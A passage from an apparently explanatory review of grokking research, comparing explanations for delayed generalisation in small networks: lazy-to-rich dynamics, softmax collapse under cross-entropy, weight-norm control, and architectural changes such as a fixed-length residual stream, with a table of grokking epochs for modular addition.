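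The approximation applies only while the weights are small, and the group do not claim that it covers all of training. To check it, they trained 50 neurons on the full table for p = 7 and compared them with the simplified equations. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of those. A second check, on XOR, is more convincing because the answer was not already familiar from work on addition. For XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit, the same reasoning predicts Hadamard functions instead of sines and cosines, and trained networks did develop them.

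### Grokking without weight decay

Gromov's networks and Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine both grok without weight decay, so weight decay can't be a general requirement for grokking. Varma and colleagues accept that these cases make their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself mildly favours efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to this effect and speeds up the switch to generalisation.

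Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) propose a different cause in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In the lazy regime, a network's weights move so little that it behaves like a kernel machine with fixed features. It can then fit its training data without learning anything useful about the task. In the rich regime, the features change. Kumar and colleagues argue that grokking occurs when a network first fits the training data in the lazy regime and only later learns better features.

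Their central experiment used polynomial regression rather than modular arithmetic. They trained a two-layer network by plain gradient descent, without weight decay, and it grokked. A factor that multiplies the network's output controls how lazy the training is, because with a large factor the network can fit the data with a tiny change in its weights. Changing this factor changed the delay before generalisation. Grokking also requires initial features that suit the target badly, and enough data for the network to generalise eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together. They found further evidence in one-layer transformers and on images of handwritten digits.

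Modular addition fits these conditions well. An ordinary kernel machine with one-hot inputs can't generalise on it, as Mallinar and colleagues explained, so a lazy network can only memorise. The lazy-to-rich account is therefore compatible with a period of circuit formation after memorisation. It differs from the three-phase explanation in that the gradient can drive this period without weight decay.

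Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why so many networks nevertheless seem to need regularisation. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, never quite reaches zero in theory, so a network that has fitted its training data can always lower its loss by scaling up its logits, even though this changes none of its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation the gradient points mostly in this direction, which delays useful learning.

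Eventually the right answer's logit leads the others by roughly 20, and in standard 32-bit precision its probability then rounds to exactly 1. The loss on that pair becomes zero, and the pair stops contributing to training. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, networks grokked without regularisation. In a separate experiment, they removed the part of each update that only rescales the weights, and the networks generalised quickly.

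These experiments suggest that the original control run without weight decay may have failed to grok because training kept increasing the transformer's logits or ran into rounding errors, rather than because the circuit requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues had found that when they reduced the precision of the loss calculation, many gradients rounded to zero and the loss began to spike suddenly. Repeating their control run with the modified softmax would help settle the question.

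Gromov's networks avoid the problem because they minimise a squared error. Their logits have fixed targets of 0 and 1, so the loss would rise if the logits kept growing. The contrary results therefore limit the claim about weight decay to networks like the original one, trained with cross-entropy and an AdamW-type optimiser. They don't contradict the observation that weight decay speeds up grokking in those networks.

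### Holding the size of the weights fixed

Weight decay shrinks the weights, and Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) separated this shrinking from the rest of training in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained plain networks with a trainable embedding in the usual way. For a given modulus and weight decay, the networks grokked at nearly the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights). For p = 59, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the training set was 30 or 65 per cent of the table. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports a similar but looser pattern across five networks, with one seed each.

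This regularity suggests that the norm of a network's weights has to fall to a critical value before the network can generalise. Truong and colleagues tested this by rescaling the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value. The networks grokked at every norm tested near that value. The norm affected only how long grokking took. This time grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling with each increase of a tenth of the critical value. In a transformer without normalisation layers, the same increase multiplied the time by about 4.5. Rescaling the weights only once made little difference, because training soon returned them to their usual size.

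Each step of weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, and the rescaling immediately reverses this. Weight decay should therefore have had almost no effect in these runs, although Truong and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. So a limit on the norm is enough for grokking, and the norm does not have to fall, even with cross-entropy and AdamW. This fits the efficiency argument, because a network with a fixed amount of weight can still lower its loss by moving weight from memorised answers to a more efficient circuit.

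Quantities other than the weight norm can also play this role. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank solutions, on problems whose solutions have those properties. The ordinary weight norm doesn't explain the delay in those cases. This also helps explain why the ℓ₁ penalty failed in 2023. The Fourier solution is sparse in its frequencies but not in its individual weights, so the penalty discouraged it.

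Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, apply an ℓ₁ penalty to the Fourier coefficients of the embedding and unembedding layers, which are sparse in the solution. They report training up to three times as fast without grokking. This confirms that pushing a network towards a few frequencies helps training, but the penalty explicitly favours such solutions, which ordinary training does not do.

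### Removing the delay by changing the architecture

Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, changed the transformer instead of the penalty. The modified network rescales its residual stream to length 1 before and after each layer, so it can store information only in the direction of a vector. It also normalises the output weights and multiplies the result by 10, which keeps every logit between −10 and 10. The task was addition modulo 113, with 30 per cent of the input pairs used for training. The table gives the average epoch at which ten seeds grokked. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are standard ways of rescaling activations that still let the network adjust their size.

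| Network | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Fixed length, weight decay 1 | 2,400 | 1,560 |
| Fixed length, no weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |

Without weight decay, the modified network was about 22 times as fast as the LayerNorm network at the lower learning rate and 9.5 times as fast at the higher one. Its training and test accuracy rose together, so there was no separate memorisation phase. A LayerNorm network with normalised output weights still had a long delay, so bounding the logits alone was not enough to remove it.

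When Yildirim kept only the five strongest frequencies in the logits of the modified networks, accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. This supports a Fourier solution but doesn't show that the networks use the Clock algorithm. In the best case reported, waves in a + b explained about 63 per cent of the variance in the MLP's activations. That is well below the mainline model's fits along its output directions, and below the 81 per cent that an exact Pizza algorithm would give.

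A second change left the lengths free and fixed all the attention weights at one third. LayerNorm networks then generalised without the usual delay for all ten seeds. Yildirim had expected flexible attention to encourage memorisation, and describes the Pizza algorithm as relying heavily on flexible attention. Zhong and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Constant attention produced their Pizza networks, which add correctly by a general rule. The faster networks may well use the Pizza algorithm too. Fixed attention also forces a network to give the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a), so training on one pair also trains it on the reversed pair.

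On a different task, permutations of five objects, eight of ten LayerNorm networks grokked within 100,000 epochs, but none of the fixed-length networks did, despite perfect training accuracy. Fixing the length therefore suits modular addition rather than improving training in general, perhaps because the vectors from a circle's center to its points all have the same length.

Interventions like these show that a particular change is enough to avoid the delay. They can't show that the feature they remove caused the delay in an ordinary transformer. Fixing the length of the residual stream also changes the gradients, and a sixfold increase in the learning rate alone made the LayerNorm networks about seven times as fast. A network that never memorises also has no cleanup phase, so we can't learn from it what ends the plateau in a network that does. A more direct test would train the mainline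 model unchanged until epoch 1,400 or 9,400, then switch off weight decay in some copies and hold the weight norm fixed in others.
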